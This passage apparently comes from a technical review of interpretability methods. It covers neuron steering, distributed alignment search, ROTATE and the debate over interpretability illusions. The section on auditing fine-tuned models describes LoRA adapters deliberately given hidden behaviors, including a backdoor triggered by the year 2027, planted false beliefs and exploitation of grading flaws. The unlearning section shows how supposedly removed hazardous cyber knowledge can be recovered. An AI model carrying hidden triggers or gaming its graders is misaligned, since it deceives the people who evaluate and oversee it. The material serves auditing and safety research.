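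A neuron may still be useful when there are no labeled examples of a particular harm. But choosing neurons by their strongest activations doesn't show what they miss, as with the SAE latent that detected most words beginning with S but not "short". Labeled examples would reveal such gaps, and could also be used to train a classifier.

To steer models, Shone and Dunlap added a neuron's output vector w to the residual stream, which can be done whether or not the neuron is active. This influenced the models' behavior about as well as trained steering methods did.

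This kind of steering uses the neuron basis to select a direction, but it does not depend on the axes of the residual stream. The vector w usually has nonzero entries in thousands of coordinates, and the researcher adds all of them. If w resembled a random direction, keeping only the largest 10 percent of its entries by magnitude would discard more than half of its squared length.

### Finding hidden behavior in fine-tuned models

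Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so neuron 2760 of a layer in the new model began as neuron 2760 of that layer in the old one. An auditor can compare the two directly, without the neuron matching that separately trained networks require. Shone and Dunlap made such comparisons in models deliberately given backdoors or other flaws, and found that fine-tuning tended to reuse the functions neurons had acquired in pre-training. Descriptions of the original neurons can therefore help explain the new behavior.

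They then tested auditors on 68 LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behavior. 凤凰网 reports that 58 had a hidden behavior, such as a planted false belief or a tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is graded, and that the other ten had none. One adapter made the model discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behavior never appeared in the model's answers.

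Claude Opus 5.5 audited each model three times with each set of tools, without knowing what the model had been trained to do. The table gives the results for the 58 adapters with hidden behavior.

| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| Model outputs only | 40% |
| Also steering along the largest direction of change from fine-tuning | 61% |
| Also neuron readings | 75% |

Neuron readings added the last 14 percentage points, less than the 21 from steering. With these readings, the auditor identified the Israeli food behavior in all three attempts. The percentages exclude the clean adapters, so they do not measure false alarms. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers using the training descriptions, which would not exist in a real audit.

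Auditors can also work from the change in weights without choosing individual neurons. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weight matrices and monitors activations along them. Across 13 models with backdoors, it flagged between 44 and 100 percent of the responses in which the trigger was present. It also detected 91 percent of queries about content that models had supposedly unlearned. If the residual stream is rotated, these directions rotate with it, so the method does not assume that single coordinates have meaning.

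### Unlearning that hides knowledge

The recognizable trace left by an unlearned topic suggests that the model still treats that topic differently. Shone and Dunlap studied what happens to the knowledge itself in public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. The usual test, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25 percent, about what random guessing among the four letters would give.

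The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the answers. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning, according to ifeng.com. Some wrong answers may sound implausible, so a model that had never seen the hazardous text would be a useful comparison. Even so, the result shows that a model that scores near chance on the letters may still recognize the answers.

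Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it. They found two main mechanisms. In one, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In the other, the model seems to compute the correct answer in its middle layers but suppresses it near the output. Four methods did this by increasing the activations of neurons that are active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

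Interventions on the unlearned models support this account. Two methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted activations in a consistent direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing just that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent, according to 凤凰网. This is good evidence that the knowledge was still there, because the intervention only removes something from the activations. An auditor who compared one residual coordinate at a time could easily miss such a shift if it were spread thinly over all the coordinates.

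In some of the models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning also made suppressed answers rank first again. Those neurons could have contained some of the recovered answers, but are unlikely to have contained all of them, because removing a single fact usually took more neurons than that.

Most unlearning methods of this kind train the model instead of selecting individual weights, so these results are not direct evidence about selective synaptic dampening or edits to knowledge neurons. The same tests would apply to those methods, because changing the entries most responsible for one form of a question can lower the benchmark score while leaving the concept in other entries.

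Researchers can expose the same problem without access to a model's activations by changing how they question it. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a Microsoft Research post, describes models that seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests but revealed it when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered this information in up to 84.3 percent of tests.

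Further training is a stricter test. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning had not supplied those answers, most of them must have remained in the weights.

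## Learning the directions instead of assuming them

A researcher who doubts that neurons or coordinates are the right units can search for better directions. The search always returns some directions, so the hard part is finding out whether the model uses them.

### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm that a network implements. For example, a network might receive two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answer "true" only if both are 1. The hypothesis could be that its hidden layer has a separate variable for each input.

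To test this, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies one variable from the source run into the base run, and checks the answer. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the first variable should change the answer from "false" to "true".

In Geiger and colleagues' example, two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the units' values sum to more than 1.8. The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base input and (0.60, 1.28) for the source input. Copying the first unit's value from source to base produces (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output stays "false". If the researcher first undoes the rotation, the vectors are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true". The network does represent the two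 variables, but they don't lie along its units' axes.

DAS learns the rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of coordinates, k, for the variable. An orthogonal matrix R rotates the activations from both runs, the source's first k rotated coordinates replace those of the base, and Rᵀ rotates the result back. With r₁, …, rₖ as the first k rows of R, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + Σᵢ (rᵢ·h_source − rᵢ·h_base) rᵢ

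The later layers then compute an answer. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make the network's answers match those the hypothetical algorithm would give after the same swap as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two answers match. Boundless DAS, a later version introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap.

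Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesized that the network first works out whether each pair matches. DAS reached 100 percent accuracy in the first layer, where guessing gives 50. The best groups of neurons from a brute-force search reached 60 percent, and the axis-aligned arrangement closest to the learned rotation reached 73. The variables seemed to be spread across neurons, even though these were ReLU neurons, whose axes the architecture singles out. But the brute-force search covered only groups of adjacent neurons, so it could have missed a better grouping.

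A perfect score can still leave it unclear what the directions represent. In a BERT model that judged whether one sentence implies another, 256 directions seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second learned rotation split them almost perfectly into representations of the two words, so the directions held the words rather than the relation between them. The same kind of split failed in the network that compared pairs, which is evidence that this network did represent whether objects matched.

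### Comparisons with coordinates and SAEs

A direction that changes the intended concept may change others too. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for both effects. A model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher replaces the part of its activation that supposedly represents the continent with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". After the same replacement, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The benchmark averages the success rates of these two tests over attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations.

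The table gives results for the residual stream of Llama 2 7B. Masking selects individual residual coordinates to replace. Both masking and DAS learn from examples of the answers the model should give after a replacement.

| What the method replaces | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Residual coordinates (masking) | 52.2 | 49.8 |
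| Learned directions (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Residual coordinates, trained on both tests | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Learned directions, trained on both tests | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A method that changed nothing would score about 50, because it would pass the second test and fail the first, so most of these scores are modest. Masking and DAS receive the same training examples, so the difference of 4 to 12 points between them shows the benefit of better axes. The SAE was at a disadvantage because it was not trained on the desired answers. It also reconstructs activations imperfectly, which can disturb attributes that should stay the same.

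Some attributes were hard to separate with any of the five methods that learned from labels or desired answers. A direction that changed a city's country also tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude also tended to change together. The methods had different training objectives, so the difficulty probably comes from how the model represents these attributes.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark with four tasks and several models, gave a similar result. DAS was the best method for locating a concept within a hidden vector, while SAE latents were no better than the vector's original coordinates. SAEs may still be useful for finding concepts nobody has thought of, which DAS cannot do because it needs a hypothesis.

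### Splitting a neuron's weights

DAS also needs many runs of the model. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, which finds directions from the weights alone. ROTATE takes a neuron's input or output weight vector w and searches for several directions close to w that each relate to only a few tokens.

Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix U gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a few scores are extreme and the rest are small, their kurtosis is high. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The typical single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of the random ones in Llama 2 7B, and 95 percent in OLMo 7B. ROTATE therefore looks for a matrix R that minimizes

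loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis(URw)) + 1 − cos(w, Rw)

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the others penalize moving away from w. Despite the method's name, R is a reflection, I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖², with a learned vector h. A single reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so only the penalty terms keep the search close to w. After finding a direction, called a vocabulary channel, ROTATE hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again. In the experiments, it did this 50 times for each weight vector.

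Like the J-lens, ROTATE relies on the axes of the vocabulary, not on the residual stream's arbitrary ones.

To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in two models. They counted a channel as faithful if text written to match its description activated the neuron significantly more than other text did. To test completeness, they gave a language model a text that activated the neuron and had it choose the best explanation from five channel descriptions, only one of which belonged to that neuron. For comparison, they also used the latents of public SAEs that aligned best with each neuron's weights. The table gives percentages, and the SAE results use the better of two ways to describe the latents.

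| Model and layer | Faithful, ROTATE | Faithful, SAE | Complete, ROTATE | Complete, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71 | 49 | 55 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58 | 46 | 49 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46 | 34 | 55 | 42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47 | 37 | 60 | 49 |

Random channels scored between 17 and 25 percent. The comparison favors ROTATE somewhat, because the SAEs were trained to reconstruct activations rather than to split weights. The researchers also chose layers where weights align well with the vocabulary.

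Removing a channel from a neuron's output weights made that channel's tokens 87 to 90 percent less frequent in the model's descriptions of the weight vector, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent. On the input side, removing a channel nearly eliminated the neuron's activation on the texts assigned to that channel. Part of this result follows from the setup, because the researchers had assigned each text to the channel whose dot product with the text's activation was largest.

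Descriptions of neurons based on these channels also beat descriptions based on the texts that activate a neuron most. ROTATE's advantage over the best method using such texts was largest for moderately strong activations, where it won 63 to 69 percent of comparisons. This addresses a weakness of relying on those texts, which can hide a neuron's other roles.

The output channels seem to conflict with Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, since a neuron adds all its output channels to the stream whenever it fires. Both results could be right if most channels are weak, because the highest token scores would then come from the strongest one. Some channels might also be artifacts of the search. Applying ROTATE to random vectors would show how often it finds intelligible channels in vectors that don't come from a neuron.

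### Activating a dormant pathway

Changing a model's answer by swapping a learned direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply returns its input x. It has three hidden units:

hidden: h = (x, 0, x)

output: y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

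Suppose we now swap the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the disconnected unit and the dormant one. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They differ by 2.83 along this direction, and moving the base vector by that amount gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The information came from the disconnected unit and reached the output through the dormant one, although neither normally contributes to the answer.

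MLP layers offer plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used a task where the model reads that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then gave something away, and must name Mary as the recipient. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name comes first, once in the neurons of one MLP layer and once in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100 percent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

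| What the swap replaces | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared without its disconnected part, which the attention heads known to use this information cannot read. Replacing the activations of all the MLP's neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction in the MLP after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so such a direction can exist even if the layer has learned nothing about the task.

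The researchers found the same problem with facts. A swap could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by activating a dormant pathway. They showed that such a swap corresponds to a small edit of the layer's weights, which explains why earlier work could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They consider these effects facts about a network's geometry that interpretability methods should be able to discover. They also argue that the test for an illusion would reject good explanations. In the small network, they split the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only the connected part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is just 20 percent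 of the full effect, even though this unit carries the signal.

The same calculation gives 40 percent for the supposedly illusory direction. The figures also depend on leaving the connected part shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as swapping that subspace requires, both directions produce the full change to 5. Neither version of the test identifies the illusory direction in this example.

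Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem with the small network. Its hidden layer is linear, so nothing privileges its three axes, and which direction is "real" depends on the choice of axes. If the axes are rotated so that one lies along (0.71, 0.71, 0), the activation along that axis is 0.71x and its output weight is 1.41, so it carries the whole signal. The other two axes can then be chosen so that one is disconnected and the other dormant.

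Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They consider this less plausible because attention heads and MLP layers seem to have different functions. Their case against the MLP direction therefore depends on treating components as meaningful units, much as other methods treat neurons.

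Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a task, so a component still matters if swapping it removes almost half of the model's preference. The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger, because DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and had no other pairs to show that the direction generalized.

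The two groups got similar measurements despite the dispute. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, swapping a residual-stream direction succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for an MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it. They also recommend checking which components write and read the direction.

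### Controls on random networks

A search with more adjustable numbers is more likely to succeed by accident. A rotation in 16 dimensions has 120 of them, and one in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million. Geiger and colleagues therefore ran DAS on random, untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS scored no better than chance on small networks, but its score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, so even a rotation can find usable structure in a random network.

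Almost any hypothesis can succeed if the map is more flexible than a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any invertible function, any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for that task, under a few further assumptions, including that the hidden layer preserves all information about the input. An unrestricted map can rearrange the hidden states however the algorithm requires, so the map itself can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

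The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map or that the map will work on new inputs, but experiments showed that both can happen. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on new examples. On the task with two pairs of objects, the maps scored over 80 percent for a small random network. On the task with two names, they reached 100 percent for random language models that could not do the task. Rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

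These results make recent benchmark gains harder to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods improved substantially on earlier ones in a contest based on MIB. The models may store some concepts in a non-linear form, or the methods may compute part of the answer themselves. Running the same search on a random version of the model would help distinguish these explanations, especially if the search had equal freedom in both models.

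### Whether a direction has one meaning

Restricting the search to directions makes sense only if a direction has a consistent effect. Many researchers assume that adding more of a direction makes its concept stronger, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample to each assumption.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly the vector is added to the model's activations. One of the tasks is to write responses with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, two vectors each steer the model toward a different task, but their sum steers it toward an unrelated third task.

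Nonlinear layers make such effects possible. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the strengths of two directions. The neuron activates when both directions are present at strength 1, but stays at 0 when only one is. Either direction alone activates it only at strengths above 1.5. Neurons with different thresholds could therefore give one direction different effects at different strengths.

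Because Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, they may not be directions that the model itself uses. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives, such as SAE directions or differences between average activations, are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. He invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes his examples. But a vector can steer well without being a direction the model uses, as the dormant pathway shows. It would help to know whether the model's activations on ordinary text reach these four strengths along the vector. If they don't, the experiment reveals more about how the model responds to unusual interventions than about how it represents concepts.

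Hewitt accepts that some directions may still work linearly, but his results show that researchers need to test this for each direction, at each strength and in each combination they plan to use. For example, testing the safety of a steering vector at one strength does not establish what it does at twice that strength.

The experiments don't favor neurons or residual coordinates over learned directions. Rotating the residual stream would rotate the steering vectors with it and leave their effects unchanged, so the results don't depend on where the axes lie. A coordinate axis and the vector that a neuron writes to the stream are also directions, and either could have different effects at different strengths. Finding the right axes therefore wouldn't by itself show what a value along one of them means.
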